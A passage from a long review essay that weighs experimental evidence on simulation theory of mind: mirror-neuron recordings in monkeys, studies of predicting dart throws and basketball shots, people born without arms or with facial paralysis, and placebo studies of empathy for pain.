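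This is a weaker kind of match than Gallese and Goldman's proposal needs. Before the brain could use its code for acting to interpret what the monkey sees, another part of the brain would have to rotate and stretch the activity in the right way. Zhao and Schieber suggest that other regions might do something like this, but also that the activity during watching could instead represent what the monkey might do in response. Those responses could correspond one to one with the observed actions without being the same actions, just as a chess player's replies can correspond to an opponent's moves.

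### Which neurons carry the match

Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions*, found more overlap. They recorded 433 premotor neurons while monkeys grasped four objects, each with a different grip, and while the monkeys watched a person do the same. Of these neurons, 285 were mirror neurons, 240 of which had enough trials to analyse. The team classed 67 of the 240 as congruent, meaning that ranking the four grips by the neuron's firing rate gave a similar order whether the monkey was acting or watching.

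They then looked for the main patterns in which the neurons varied together. The ten main patterns from watching accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in the neurons' activity during watching but only 27 per cent during acting. The ten from acting accounted for 65 per cent of the variation during acting and 33 per cent during watching. The overlap was partial but greater than chance.

Cross-condition decoding worked in both directions from the middle of the movement until the end of the hold. It depended on the 67 congruent neurons, since decoding failed with 67 neurons picked at random from the rest. This is partly expected because the team had selected the congruent neurons for responding alike in the two conditions. After canonical correlation, the other neurons also supported some decoding, though less accurately. Chatzimichail and colleagues conclude that matching is a matter of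 degree.

Another of their results is harder to reconcile with simulation. They fitted a model to predict hand movements from neural activity. When they fitted it to activity during watching, it also predicted the monkey's own movements, but when they fitted it to activity during acting, it failed to predict the movements that the monkey watched. An observer that uses itself as a template needs the model to transfer from acting to watching. Chatzimichail and colleagues suggest that activity during acting contains components that are absent during watching.

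Their design also paired each object with only one grip, so some of the shared code could reflect the object rather than the movement. They reply that in their earlier work, hand movements explained much more of the activity during watching than the objects did. Pomper and colleagues avoided the problem by using identical objects, and they found a shared code only in some neurons and at some moments.

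### Disturbing the human mirror regions

Recordings can show what mirror neurons respond to, but not whether an observer needs them. In *Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions*, Thompson, Bird and Catmur (2022) tested this in people by disturbing the left inferior frontal gyrus, which probably contains mirror neurons and which many researchers regard as the human counterpart of F5.

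Thirty-six people saw a phrase and then a still picture of a hand miming an action, and judged whether the two matched. Some phrases described the action ("to turn") and others the intention behind it ("to open"). Shortly after each picture appeared, two magnetic pulses disturbed either the left inferior frontal gyrus or, for comparison, a point at the top of the head. A control task used pictures of household appliances.

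Judgements about hands took 885 milliseconds on average when the pulses disturbed the frontal region, compared with 788 for the top of the head. The difference for appliances was smaller and could have been due to chance. The slowing was about the same for actions and intentions. But people whose judgements of actions slowed more also slowed more in judging intentions. Once the researchers allowed for the effect on actions, they found no separate effect on intentions, though the statistical evidence that there was none was weak. People probably slowed on both because they must identify an action before they can work out its purpose.

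Thompson and colleagues then scanned the brains of 37 people during a similar task. Several mirror regions responded more to hand actions than to the workings of appliances, but none responded more to intentions than to actions. The extra activity for intentions appeared in regions that people use to think about others' beliefs and reasons.

These results support the claim that mirror regions help people recognise what someone is doing, but not the larger claim that these regions reveal why. The results concern whole regions, which contain many cells that are not mirror neurons. Still pictures also leave out the movement that a motor simulation would track.

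### Hickok, Heyes and the replies from Parma

Gregory Hickok, a neuroscientist who studies speech, argued in 2009 that nobody had shown that monkeys need mirror neurons to understand actions. People understand actions they cannot perform, such as a bird's flight. Brain damage can leave someone barely able to speak but still able to understand speech well, which would be surprising if listeners depended on their own speech-producing system. Hickok thinks mirror neurons are more likely to help an animal choose its own actions in response to what it sees.

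The Parma group's main reply is that there is more than one kind of understanding. Giacomo Rizzolatti, who led the original research, and the philosopher Corrado Sinigaglia accept that people can recognise an action by sight alone. They say that mirror neurons add an understanding "from the inside", which draws on the observer's own ability to act. This distinction makes Hickok's examples less damaging, but it also makes the claim harder to test. As Pomper and colleagues point out, researchers would have to define this understanding in a way that an experiment can measure, then manipulate the neurons and see whether it changes.

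The Parma group also points to neurons that respond differently to the same grasp depending on its purpose. Some fire when a person picks up food to eat it but not when the person is going to put it in a container. Simone, Ferrari and Fogassi, who compared F5 with a parietal area connected to it, say that area plays a role in understanding intentions. Chatzimichail and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for some of these responses. People move their hands slightly differently for different purposes, so a neuron might be responding to the movement alone. They also cite recordings by Bonini and colleagues in which 71 per cent of neurons in the ventral premotor cortex, which includes F5, responded differently to different grips and only 13 per cent responded to goals alone.

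Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, has a different objection: she argues that mirror neurons are a product of ordinary associative learning. A monkey that watches its own hand grasp food sees and performs a grasp at the same time, which strengthens the connection between seeing the action and performing it. On this account, the cells need not have evolved for understanding others.

In 2007 Caroline Catmur, Vincent Walsh and Heyes showed that training can reverse mirror responses in people. Normally, watching someone move their index finger makes the muscles of one's own index finger easier to activate. After people had practised moving their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and the other way round, this pattern reversed.

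Heyes's account would also explain why so many mirror neurons respond to one action when the animal performs it and a different action when the animal observes it. Animals often see one action while performing another, as when one hands over food and the other takes it, and learning would connect those actions too. The account doesn't rule out simulation, since a learned connection can still engage the observer's motor system. But it implies that one's own actions will be a good template only where experience has paired seeing an action with performing it.

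Researchers in Parma have replied that learning alone cannot explain mirror neurons. Pier Francesco Ferrari and colleagues reported that newborn macaques briefly copy some human facial movements, before they have had much chance to learn to connect seeing a movement with making it. Nobody has shown that mirror neurons are responsible for this, and critics doubt how much newborns imitate.

The two sides also disagree about whether the field is in decline. In *What Else Is Happening to the Mirror Neurons?*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that the number of papers published per year on mirror neurons peaked at 307 in 2013. They quote Heyes and Catmur, who say the mirror-neuron "brand" is "losing its appeal", and Bonini and colleagues, who reply that the field's drive is "not extinguishing but evolving".

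### Recognising an action and predicting it

An observer can recognise a grasp once it is under way, but predicting it means expecting it before it is visible. In *Mirror neurons and action observation. Is simulation involved?*, Csibra questions whether mirror neurons recognise actions by simulating them. He has argued instead that the observer first works out the goal by other means, and the motor system then fills in how the action will probably continue. On that view, mirror neurons could help with prediction even if they contribute little to recognition.

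The timing of their activity only partly supports this idea. Pomper and colleagues found that the neurons began to distinguish observed actions as the hand approached the object, when the actions first began to look different, and distinguished them best once the object had reached its final position, when there was little left to predict. Chatzimichail and colleagues found that the neurons carried information about the monkey's own grip as soon as the object appeared. When the monkey watched a person, they carried no information about the person's grip until the person moved, even though each object always went with the same grip.

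Zhao and Schieber found activity closer to anticipation. In their task, a signal indicated the object, and the monkey or person then had to wait before moving. As a monkey watched someone wait, its neural activity began to shift towards the patterns that would appear when the movement started. The shift was weaker than when the monkey was about to move itself. This result shows that the neurons' activity can change before the monkey sees the movement, but not that the monkey was simulating the person, because the monkeys knew the task well and could have learned what came next.

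Chatzimichail and colleagues argue that mirror neurons work somewhat like a forward model and help an observer notice when a movement departs from its expected course. The researchers could predict neural activity that distinguished the grips from 200 milliseconds of hand movement early in a reach, but they did not test whether the monkeys could make a similar prediction.

A lesion study by Ninomiya and colleagues (2020), which Pomper and colleagues discuss, connects F5 with behaviour. After the researchers damaged F5 neurons that project to the medial prefrontal cortex, the monkeys became worse at noticing when another individual had made a wrong choice. To notice this, a monkey needs some expectation of what the right choice would bring. However, the researchers selected the neurons by where they project, not by whether they were mirror neurons.

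It is also unclear whose goal the neurons represent. Pomper and colleagues propose changing only the actor's reward, in a way the observer can foresee. If the activity of the observer's neurons varies with the actor's expected reward, they represent the actor's pursuit of a goal, as the self-as-template hypothesis requires. If it varies only with the observer's own reward, the observing monkey is monitoring whether the actor's action will bring it what it wants.

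The most direct test of whether mirror neurons help a monkey predict another's actions would be to silence them only while the monkey watches, and see whether it can still anticipate how an action will end. Zhao and Schieber write that current methods cannot manipulate neurons this selectively.

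## Does being able to perform an action help one predict it?

Researchers cannot yet silence mirror neurons selectively, so much of the evidence on prediction has to come from behaviour. If observers predict actions with their own motor system, they should do best with actors whose motor systems resemble theirs. The closest possible match is a recording of themselves, because the observer's and actor's parameters are then nearly identical and there should be almost no mapping mismatch.

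### Watching oneself throw a dart

Knoblich and Flach (2001), in *Predicting the Effects of Actions*, tested this with 104 people in Munich who had played darts only occasionally. Each participant practised until they could hit the top, middle and bottom thirds of a board five times in a row. The researchers then filmed them from the side and kept clips of ten hits on each third. Every clip stopped just before the dart left the hand.

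At least a week later, each participant watched two tapes, one of themselves and one of a partner who was also a participant. Each tape had two blocks of 60 clips, and after each clip the participants said which third the dart had hit, without feedback. Both partners watched the same two tapes in the same order, so differences in how easy people's throws are to read could not produce a self-advantage.

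Some participants saw the thrower's head and body, some saw the body without the head, and some saw only the arm. Knoblich and Flach used d′ ("d-prime") to measure how well participants could tell throws to neighbouring thirds of the board apart, with 0 meaning they were guessing. The three groups averaged 0.79, 0.60 and 0.48, so people predicted better when they could see more of the thrower.

In the first half of the trials, participants had a d′ of 0.59 for their own throws and 0.57 for the other person's. In the second half the figures were 0.74 and 0.60, and this self-advantage appeared in all three groups. The advantage was small, since an unbiased viewer with a d′ of 0.60 would choose correctly between two neighbouring thirds about 62 per cent of the time, and one with a d′ of 0.74 about 64 per cent. Over the whole experiment the self-advantage could have been due to chance (p = 0.09),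 so the evidence for it is its growth from the first half to the second.

Knoblich and Flach had expected a delay because people seldom see themselves from the side. They think that viewers begin by relying on outward cues such as posture, and need time to combine what they see with a throw they imagine making. Visual familiarity is also an unlikely explanation, since most people have seen others throw from the side more often than they have seen themselves do it.

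However, participants knew whose throws they were watching and may have tried harder to predict their own. To counter this explanation, Knoblich and Flach cite a study in which people predicted the next stroke in handwriting samples. They did better with their own writing from the start, although nobody had told them whose it was.

Another limit is that every clip showed a throw that hit the third of the board it was aimed at, so a viewer who could recognise the aim did not need to predict anything about the dart. The experiment therefore tests how well people recognise an intention from a movement at least as much as how well they predict the movement's result.

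### Duets with oneself

Musicians who play together have to predict one another, because a player who waited to hear each note before joining in would always be late. In *Pianists duet better when they play with themselves* (2007), pianists recorded one part of several duets and later played the other part along with their own recordings or other people's. They synchronized better with their own recordings. The hypothesis was that each player simulates the partner's part based on how they would play it themselves.

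Familiarity is harder to rule out here than with darts, since pianists have heard themselves play far more than they have heard a stranger. But pianists also synchronise better with other pianists who prefer a similar tempo, according to *A conceptual review on action-perception coupling in the musicians' brain*. *Listeners are better at predicting speakers similar to themselves* reports a comparable result for speech. People were better at judging when an utterance would end if the speaker was themselves or someone similar than if the speaker was dissimilar.

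The review of musicians also reports that practising a partner's part can make a pianist coordinate less well with that partner. The pianist then expects the partner to play the part with the pianist's own timing, which is a mapping mismatch.

Brain stimulation gives more direct evidence that pianists use their motor system for a partner's part. *Cortico-cerebellar audio-motor regions coordinate self and other in musical joint action* describes experiments in which pianists played the right-hand part of a duet while a partner played the left-hand part. Magnetic pulses disturbed the area of the pianists' motor cortex that controls the left hand, which they were not using. The pulses disrupted their playing more when they had practised the left-hand part beforehand.

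### What athletes see in a movement

To separate the effects of playing basketball and watching it, Salvatore Aglioti and colleagues (2008) compared expert players with novices and with coaches and sports journalists, who had watched a great deal of basketball but did not play at an expert level. As the review *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way during Human-Human vs. Human-Machine* recounts, all three groups watched films of free throws and predicted whether the ball would go in. The players were better than both other groups at predicting successful shots before the ball had left the shooter's hand.

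Aglioti and colleagues also measured how easily magnetic pulses to the brain activated the viewers' muscles. Watching the shots made activation easier in players and expert watchers, but not in novices. Only the players' muscles responded more strongly to misses than to successful shots. Mulligan and Hodges (2019) note in *Motor simulation in action prediction; Sport specific considerations* that this muscle response did not closely follow the accuracy of people's predictions. The motor activity may therefore accompany a prediction without producing it.

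Later basketball studies cast some doubt on the players' advantage. Li and Feng (2020), in *The effects of sport expertise and shot results*, tested 88 men and found that players predicted shots better than non-athletes only once the ball was falling towards the basket, and only for shots that went in. *The Effect of Judgement Bias on Cue Utilization for Shot Prediction* describes similar findings, including one in which experts were less accurate than novices about their own missed shots. A viewer who tends to expect success will do well on successful shots and badly on misses. This bias could come from players using their own motor systems as the template, since their shots usually succeed, but it could also be ordinary optimism.

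Motor experience can mislead. Mulligan and Hodges describe an experiment in which researchers edited videos of football penalty kicks so that the ball did not go where the kicker's body suggested. Skilled kickers were fooled more often than goalkeepers or novices. In a second experiment with the same videos, magnetic stimulation of the premotor cortex made both kickers and goalkeepers less accurate. This is better evidence than muscle responses that the motor system plays a causal role in prediction, although stimulating one part of the brain can also affect the regions connected to it.

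### Practising in the dark

Expert players have usually watched their sport for years as well as played it. In *Throwing in the dark*, Mulligan and Hodges (2014) tried to separate the effects of watching and doing by controlling what novices saw while they learned to throw darts. One group practised normally. A second could not see their throws and only found out where each dart had landed. A third group watched without throwing, and a fourth did neither. Before and after the practice period, all four groups predicted the results of throws from video clips that ended early.

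Both groups that had thrown darts improved by about the same amount, while the watchers did no better than people who had not practised. People therefore did not need to see the action to get better at predicting it from sight.

One would expect this if practice builds a forward model that people can reuse for someone else's throw. But in the doctoral thesis *Evidence for the neuromotor simulation hypothesis in action prediction*, Mulligan notes that the blindfold group might instead have formed a visual idea of the throw from how it felt and then compared the video with that, without using their motor system when making the prediction.

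The watchers had only watched passively, so their failure doesn't show that visual learning is useless. In a later experiment, *Evidence for dual mechanisms of action prediction dependent on acquired visual-motor experiences* (2016), one group of novices threw darts while another learned to match incomplete throws with their outcomes. Both groups became better at predicting.

### Keeping the arm busy

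The 2016 experiment also tested whether people used their motor system while predicting. During some clips, participants pushed against a force gauge with their right arm, the same arm the thrower in the video used. If viewers simulate a throw with the same part of their motor system that would perform it, the pushing should interfere with their predictions.

Pushing with the right arm made predictions less accurate only for people who had learned by throwing. According to Mulligan and Hodges's later account, the throwers' accuracy fell by 21 per cent when they pushed with the right arm and by less than 1 per cent when they pushed with the left. The group that had learned from video lost about 3 per cent, which could have been due to chance. Those whose own throwing had improved most tended to lose the most accuracy when pushing. Distraction alone can't explain the difference between arms,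 because pushing with the left arm is about as distracting.

An earlier experiment found the same interference in experienced dart players, whose accuracy dropped to the level of novices. The drop was the same whether they watched themselves or someone else. So people can use their own motor system to predict a throw even when the other person doesn't throw exactly as they do.

The results were different when the same people learned in both ways. In *Evidence for the dominance of visual-perceptual mechanisms of action prediction*, Mulligan, Scott and Hodges (2025) gave 40 people a day of throwing and a day of watching and predicting, in either order. Those who threw first had trouble predicting on the first day when their right arm was busy. After a day of visual practice, they predicted as well as before, and keeping the arm busy no longer interfered. Those who started with visual practice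 showed no such interference on either day, even after learning to throw, and were more accurate overall.

This suggests that people don't automatically rely on motor simulation once they know how to perform an action. If they have learned to judge it by sight, they seem to go on doing so. The interference itself is also not firmly established. In *Motor models in action prediction*, a master's-style training study in which some people practised with a weight on the wrist, Chan did not reproduce it, perhaps because the participants only had to press the gauge lightly.

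### Experts who learned to predict novices

If people use part of the same system to throw and to predict throws, learning to predict someone else's throws might change their own throwing. *Shared Mechanisms in the Estimation of Self-Generated Actions*, by Tsuyoshi Ikegami and Gowrishankar Ganesh, examines this reverse effect, which they first reported in 2014.

In one study, 16 expert dart players watched video of 120 throws by a novice who was aiming for the centre of the board. The video hid the dart's flight. After each throw, the experts predicted which of 11 zones the dart had hit, and an experimenter then told them the correct answer. In a separate session, they predicted how many pins a novice bowler would knock down.

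Between blocks of video, the experts threw darts themselves. A switch in the left hand turned off the room light as they released the dart, so they could not see where it went. They then placed a magnet on a second board to show where they thought it had landed.

The experts became better at predicting both novices, but their own throws got worse only after they watched darts. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because it should have had the same effect in the bowling session. The average position of the experts' darts moved away from the centre, though their throws were no more scattered, and they still placed the magnet near the centre. They had become worse at knowing the results of their own actions, which Ikegami and Ganesh explain as a change in the forward model.

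To check whether the experts had merely picked up bad habits from watching a novice, the researchers showed novice dart throws to 16 experts, most of them from the first experiment. This time they falsely told the experts that the novice was aiming at various unknown targets, and they no longer said where each dart had landed. The experts' predictions improved much less, and their own throws did not get significantly worse, so seeing clumsy throws was evidently not enough to harm their performance. However, these experts also didn't hear about a long series of misses, which might have had some effect of its own in the first experiment.

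Wolpert and colleagues had suggested that a person could allow for differences between themselves and someone else by keeping their own system as an unchanged template and adding a separate correction. If the experts had done this, learning about a novice should not have affected their own throws. It did, so they seem to have changed the template, at least over a single session.

### People who have never had arms

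All these people could throw or learn to throw. If recognising an action depends on mentally imitating it with the same body part, people born without arms should have trouble recognising actions that others perform with their arms. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested five such people in 2016 and found that they recognised ordinary mimed actions normally. They later tested three more. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) compares all eight with 27 people of similar age who had typical limbs.

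In the first task, an actress mimed 20 actions, such as playing a guitar. Participants saw each mime in 14 clips of increasing length, starting at a third of a second, and said after each clip what they thought the action was. People born without arms needed a median of 4.3 clips to recognise an action, and the comparison group needed 4.7. The data were about six times as likely under the hypothesis that people born without arms were at least as good as the comparison group as under the hypothesis that they were worse.

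The second task removed most of the visual information. The actor appeared only as 12 moving dots, which marked the head and the main joints. Twenty of the clips showed arm actions, such as fishing, and 20 showed actions that people could recognise without seeing the arms, such as walking backwards. One of the eight participants had no legs either, so the researchers analysed that person separately. The median scores for the others were:

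| | Arm actions (out of 20) | Other actions (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven people born without arms | 10 | 18 |
| Comparison group | 14 | 17 |

The participant without arms or legs did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action, as one would expect if people use the motor programmes for their own limbs to make sense of the dots.

In the third task, an actor mimed the same 20 arm actions in ordinary video. Both groups recognised nearly all of them, averaging about 19.9 for people born without arms and 19.5 for the others, so the actions were familiar to both groups. Scores this close to the maximum could hide a small difference between the groups, but the first task had no such ceiling effect and showed no deficit.

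### Why Vannuscorps and Caramazza changed their minds

The 2016 study had also used the moving dots. Three of the five people had particular trouble with arm actions, but the other two did slightly better with arm actions than with leg actions, relative to the comparison group. Vannuscorps and Caramazza concluded from these two that vision alone can be enough even when there is very little to see.

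The researchers later noticed that this advantage was not exceptional, since about 30 per cent of people with typical limbs would show a larger one. The two participants might therefore have done better if they had had arms, so their good scores did not rule out a contribution from motor experience. With only five participants, the study could easily have missed such a contribution, so the researchers looked for more participants.

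The new evidence is still modest. When the researchers compared how well all eight people and the comparison group recognised arm actions shown as moving dots, the data were only 1.6 times as likely if there was a deficit as if there was none. The gap between arm and leg actions is stronger evidence. Several participants also had partial hands, and one had working hands close to the shoulders, so not all of them lacked every motor programme for hand movements.

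Vannuscorps and Caramazza now think that people usually recognise a familiar action by matching what they see with a stored description of it. When the match fails, inward imitation may help by keeping the movement in mind for longer, much as repeating a telephone number does. It may also remind the observer of an action in which they make the same movement. To support the idea that imitation helps keep a movement in mind, they cite an earlier finding that people born without arms are worse at remembering hand postures, even for a few seconds.

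### Could they have found another way?

Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, argue that normal performance in people born without arms shows that motor simulation is not strictly necessary, but cannot show that people with arms do without it. People born without arms have spent their lives watching others use theirs, and may have developed unusually good visual skills to compensate.

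Vannuscorps and Caramazza reply that some people who lose motor abilities later in life also recognise actions normally. They cite an earlier study that followed a patient, J.R., for three years as disease damaged the brain regions that control movement. J.R. found actions increasingly hard to perform but still recognised them as quickly and accurately as healthy people. Such a patient has had much less time to compensate than someone born without arms. Similarly, *Embodying functionally relevant action sounds in patients with spinal cord injury* found that people with paralysed legs recognised the sounds of leg actions as well as others did, although earlier studies had found them less sensitive to moving dots.

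Visual familiarity could still explain part of the difficulty with dots. People with arms see their own hands at work all day, from an angle at which they don't usually see anyone else's. This extra visual experience might help when the picture is poor, even if the motor system contributes nothing. Comparing arm and leg actions cannot rule this out, because someone without arms lacks both the visual and the motor experience. The blindfolded dart throwers, however, gained motor experience without seeing themselves throw, and they still became better at predicting.

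Researchers can easily mistake visual reasoning for motor simulation. People take longer to judge whether a drawing shows a left or a right hand when the hand's position would be awkward to adopt. Many researchers have taken this as a sign that people imagine moving their own hand. But in *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task*, a man born without upper limbs showed the same pattern and was as fast and accurate as other people.

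These tasks mostly concern recognition, but some evidence concerns prediction. When people watch someone reach for an object, they usually look at the object before the hand gets to it. Mulligan and Hodges cite an experiment in which observers stopped doing this when their own arms were restrained. Yet Ostarek and Bottini report that people born without hands also look ahead in this way. People with hands may therefore rely on their motor system to anticipate a reach, while people born without hands use other means.

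The two lines of evidence make it unlikely that anyone needs motor simulation to recognise or predict an action. They support a smaller role for it, as an aid when observers can't easily tell by sight what someone is doing or what the outcome will be. A clip that stops before the dart leaves the hand can pose this difficulty, as can a figure made of dots. How much simulation helps also depends on what else the observer has learned. Vannuscorps and Caramazza propose that when several methods are available, performance depends on the most efficient one. That would explain why keeping an arm busy hindered people who had only thrown darts, but not those who had first learned to judge throws by sight.

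## Do people recognise a feeling in others by having it themselves?

The people born without arms could recognise actions they had never performed, but feelings may be different. An observer can see a grasp but has to infer fear or pain from a face, a cry or a wound, and re-creating the feeling might help with that inference. Goldman made this idea central to his later work on simulation. He argued that someone who sees a frightened face undergoes a little fear, produced by the same system that produces their own fears, and attributes it to the other person.

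Goldman's main evidence came from patients with brain damage. If one system both produces an emotion and recognises it in others, as simulation theory claims, damage to that system should impair both abilities. Theory theory claims that people recognise emotions by applying knowledge about faces, so someone who could no longer feel fear should still be able to recognise it. Goldman found reports of *paired deficits* for fear, disgust and anger, in which patients had lost both abilities. He thought simulation theory explained the pairing better, because theory theory gives no reason to expect it.

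### Fear and disgust after brain damage

The best-known case for fear is SM, a woman who has lost both amygdalae, small structures deep in the brain. In 1994 Ralph Adolphs and colleagues asked her to rate the emotions in photographs of faces, and she saw much less fear in the frightened faces than other people did. She also seems to feel very little fear herself. The best-known case for disgust is NK, a man with damage to the insula, a region of cortex folded inside each side of the brain, and to the nearby basal ganglia. Andrew Calder and colleagues reported in 2000 that he scored below healthy people on a questionnaire about how disgusting he found things and on tests of recognising disgust.

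Later patients fitted the pattern less well. The philosopher Ali Yousefi Heris, who argues against Goldman, describes two people, EP and GP, who had complete damage to both amygdalae but recognised fear normally on the test SM took. SM's own difficulty may not have come from a lack of fear either. Adolphs and colleagues reported in 2005 that she hardly looked at the eyes in photographs, and that she recognised fear normally when they told her to look there. That instruction probably would not have helped if she had needed to feel fear to recognise it.

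NK also did badly with contempt and surprise, not only disgust. Another patient, MK, had similar damage but no trouble feeling or recognising disgust, though MK's damage was on the right side of the brain and NK's was on the left. A third, GG, had damage only to the insula and recognised emotions normally. Huntington's disease, which affects both the insula and the basal ganglia, at first seemed to impair recognition of disgust most. But Yousefi Heris reports that one later study found patients worse at recognising fear than disgust, and others, including one with 475 patients, found a decline in recognising all the negative emotions.

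These cases count against the idea that each emotion has its own small region of the brain, but they count less against the link between feeling an emotion and recognising it. MK could still feel disgust and recognise it, which is what Goldman would expect of someone whose disgust system had survived, wherever in the brain it is. A counterexample would have to be someone who had lost one ability and kept the other. However, losing both is weak evidence for a shared system, because an injury large enough to remove a feeling may also damage separate, neighbouring circuits that deal with faces.

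Pain allows better tests. Researchers can raise or lower it in healthy people, and a few people have never felt it.

### What an overlap in brain activity could mean

Two brain regions, the anterior insula and the anterior midcingulate cortex, become active both when people are in pain and when they see someone else in pain. Many researchers take this as a sign that people understand another's pain by partly re-creating it. Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, explain why the overlap alone cannot establish this. The same regions respond to demanding mental tasks and to striking events of all kinds, including one's own pain and other people's, so the shared activity might reflect only that something important is happening. The smallest unit of a brain scan also covers thousands of neurons, so two quite different patterns of firing can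 look identical. Finer analyses of the patterns within these regions have produced mixed evidence for a shared code for pain.

Cocks, in *hard to ignore*, quotes a study in which researchers applied pressure that would normally hurt to people born unable to feel pain. The brain regions that respond to pain reacted in the usual way, although the people felt none. Activity in these regions therefore doesn't guarantee pain, and an observer whose insula becomes active may not be feeling anything like it.

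The regions may not be necessary for feeling pain. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes a person who was still emotionally aware of pain despite widespread damage to the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides. Yet according to Mount Sinai's *Researchers Identify Area Of The Brain That Processes Empathy*, patients with damage to the anterior insula had trouble judging how people in pain were feeling, while patients with damage to the anterior cingulate did not. These results hint that the insula matters more for judging other people's pain than for feeling one's own, which would contradict Goldman's pairing of the two. But the results come from different patients and tests, so confirming this would require measuring both abilities in the same people.

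Electrodes inside the brain give a closer view than scans do. European Scientist's *can we experience the pain of others* describes a study in which Efe Soyman and colleagues recorded from the insula of patients who were watching other people in pain. The activity was related to how much pain the patients thought the others were in. A simple alarm would not need to vary with the amount of pain, but worse pain is also more striking, so the result doesn't rule out salience.

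### A fake painkiller and another person's shocks

Rütgen and colleagues changed people's own pain and checked whether their view of someone else's pain changed with it. They gave 49 people a placebo pill and persuaded them that it was a strong painkiller. Another 53 received no such treatment. Everyone then lay in a scanner and rated the pain of electric shocks given either to them or, apparently, to another person in the room.

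The fake painkiller reduced people's ratings of their own pain by 0.79 standard deviations and of the other person's pain by 0.52. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 70 per cent of the placebo group rated the other person's pain below the control group's average. The placebo group also found watching the other person's pain less unpleasant, by 0.44 standard deviations. They had less activity in the midcingulate cortex and left insula during both their own shocks and the other person's, while in the right insula the reduction was clear only for their own.

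In a second experiment, 50 people received the fake painkiller and half of them also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the receptors for the body's natural opioids. Naltrexone cancelled the placebo's effect on both people's own pain and their ratings of the other person's pain.

The researchers had told everyone that the other person's pain was unchanged. Participants who relied on this information should have given the same ratings as the control group, so the lower ratings are a case of leakage, but they do not show exactly what leaked. The participants had felt the same kind of shock themselves, and someone who had just found it mild might have reasoned that it could not be hurting the other person much. That person would still be using themselves as a template, but by making a judgement about the shock rather than by sharing a feeling.

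Later experiments from the same laboratory in Vienna narrowed the effect and then failed to find part of it. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021) rubbed a fake anaesthetic gel on the right hands of 45 people and showed them pictures of other people's hands being hurt. Injuries to right hands seemed no less painful to them than injuries to left hands, which counts against the idea that observers re-create a pain in the matching part of their own body. How bad a pain is seems to carry over from one's own experience, but its location does not seem to.

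The effect may not be specific to pain. *Beyond Sharing Unpleasant Affect* (Rütgen, Wirth and colleagues, 2021) reports that a placebo painkiller also changed how people responded to unpleasant touch, both their own and someone else's, though blocking opioids reversed the effect only for pain. Mischkowski, Crocker and Way's group found that a real painkiller, acetaminophen (paracetamol), reduces empathy for pain, and their *A Social Analgesic?* (2019) reports that it also reduces how much people share others' pleasure. Both the placebo and the drug may work partly by making people respond less to others' feelings in general.

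The most direct challenge is a preregistered experiment, in which the researchers fixed their hypotheses and analyses in advance. In *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain*, Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022) gave 45 people the fake painkiller and compared them with 45 who had none. The placebo again reduced people's own pain. But the two groups' ratings of the other person's pain, and of how unpleasant they found it, differed by only 0.04 to 0.15 standard deviations, which could easily have been due to chance. An experiment of this size would miss a true effect of half a standard deviation about one time in three, so it doesn't refute the earlier result. It suggests that the effect is smaller or less reliable than it first appeared.

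The other person was due to receive six shocks, and the same participants could prevent some of them by squeezing a handgrip. The placebo group helped less often, but only when squeezing would prevent just one shock. In an exploratory analysis, people who rated their own pain lower also rated the other person's pain as less unpleasant to watch, but this may be because some people give low ratings to everything.

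In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) tested naltrexone on its own. To remove the influence of people's beliefs about painkillers, they told 35 participants that the pill would improve the brain scan. Each person took naltrexone in one session and a dummy pill in another. People rated their own pain 0.43 standard deviations lower under naltrexone, even though the drug blocks natural opioids and so should have made the shocks hurt more. They also found watching the other person 0.36 standard deviations less unpleasant. Their estimates of the other person's pain fell by only 0.21, which could have been due to chance.

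Braunstein and colleagues take the matching direction of the first two effects as support for a shared mechanism. The support is modest, since both effects went against the prediction and the one for unpleasantness was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). They also point out that the placebo studies all come from their own laboratory and have not yet been replicated elsewhere. For predicting other people, the third rating matters most, because it is the only one of the three that is about the other person's state. There is better evidence that one's own pain affects how upsetting it is to watch someone else's than that it affects how much pain one thinks they are in.

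### Reading a smile with a face that cannot smile

According to one popular account, people recognise feelings by covertly imitating the facial expressions they see and using that imitation to understand what the expressions mean. If so, people with Moebius syndrome, who are born with severe facial paralysis, should be poor at reading faces. Some are, but the syndrome often affects vision too, so researchers cannot assume that the paralysis is the cause.

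Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020), in *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, therefore looked at individuals instead of averages. If reading faces efficiently requires imitation, then nobody with this paralysis should do it as well as other people. They tested 11 people with Moebius syndrome and 25 highly educated young adults on five difficult tasks. Participants had to:

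- name the expression in a photograph that appeared for 150 milliseconds
- do the same with photographs that appeared for one second
- identify emotions in video clips, some of them very faint
- judge states of mind such as scepticism from the eyes alone
- tell real smiles from forced ones.

Two of the 11 performed normally on all five tasks, and one of them was among the most severely paralysed. Both could make a few tiny facial movements, but they made much the same ones whichever emotion they tried to imitate, and other people could not tell from videos which emotion they were attempting. They also confused the same expressions as the comparison group did, so there was no sign that they were using an unusual method. Seven of the other nine did at least as badly at recognising people from their faces or emotions from voices, neither of which facial paralysis should affect.

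One objection to these tasks is that all five supplied the possible answers, which could hide a difficulty in recognising emotions. Studies of Moebius syndrome conflict, and on one reading people with the syndrome do well when they choose from a list of emotions and much worse when they have to come up with the word themselves.

The result is also compatible with Goldman's central claim. A person whose face cannot move can still be happy, frightened or disgusted, and could in principle re-create those feelings on seeing someone else's face without imitating it. The two participants show only that covert imitation with the face is not necessary for recognising a feeling. Testing whether the feeling itself is necessary would require people who have never had it.

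### People who have never felt pain

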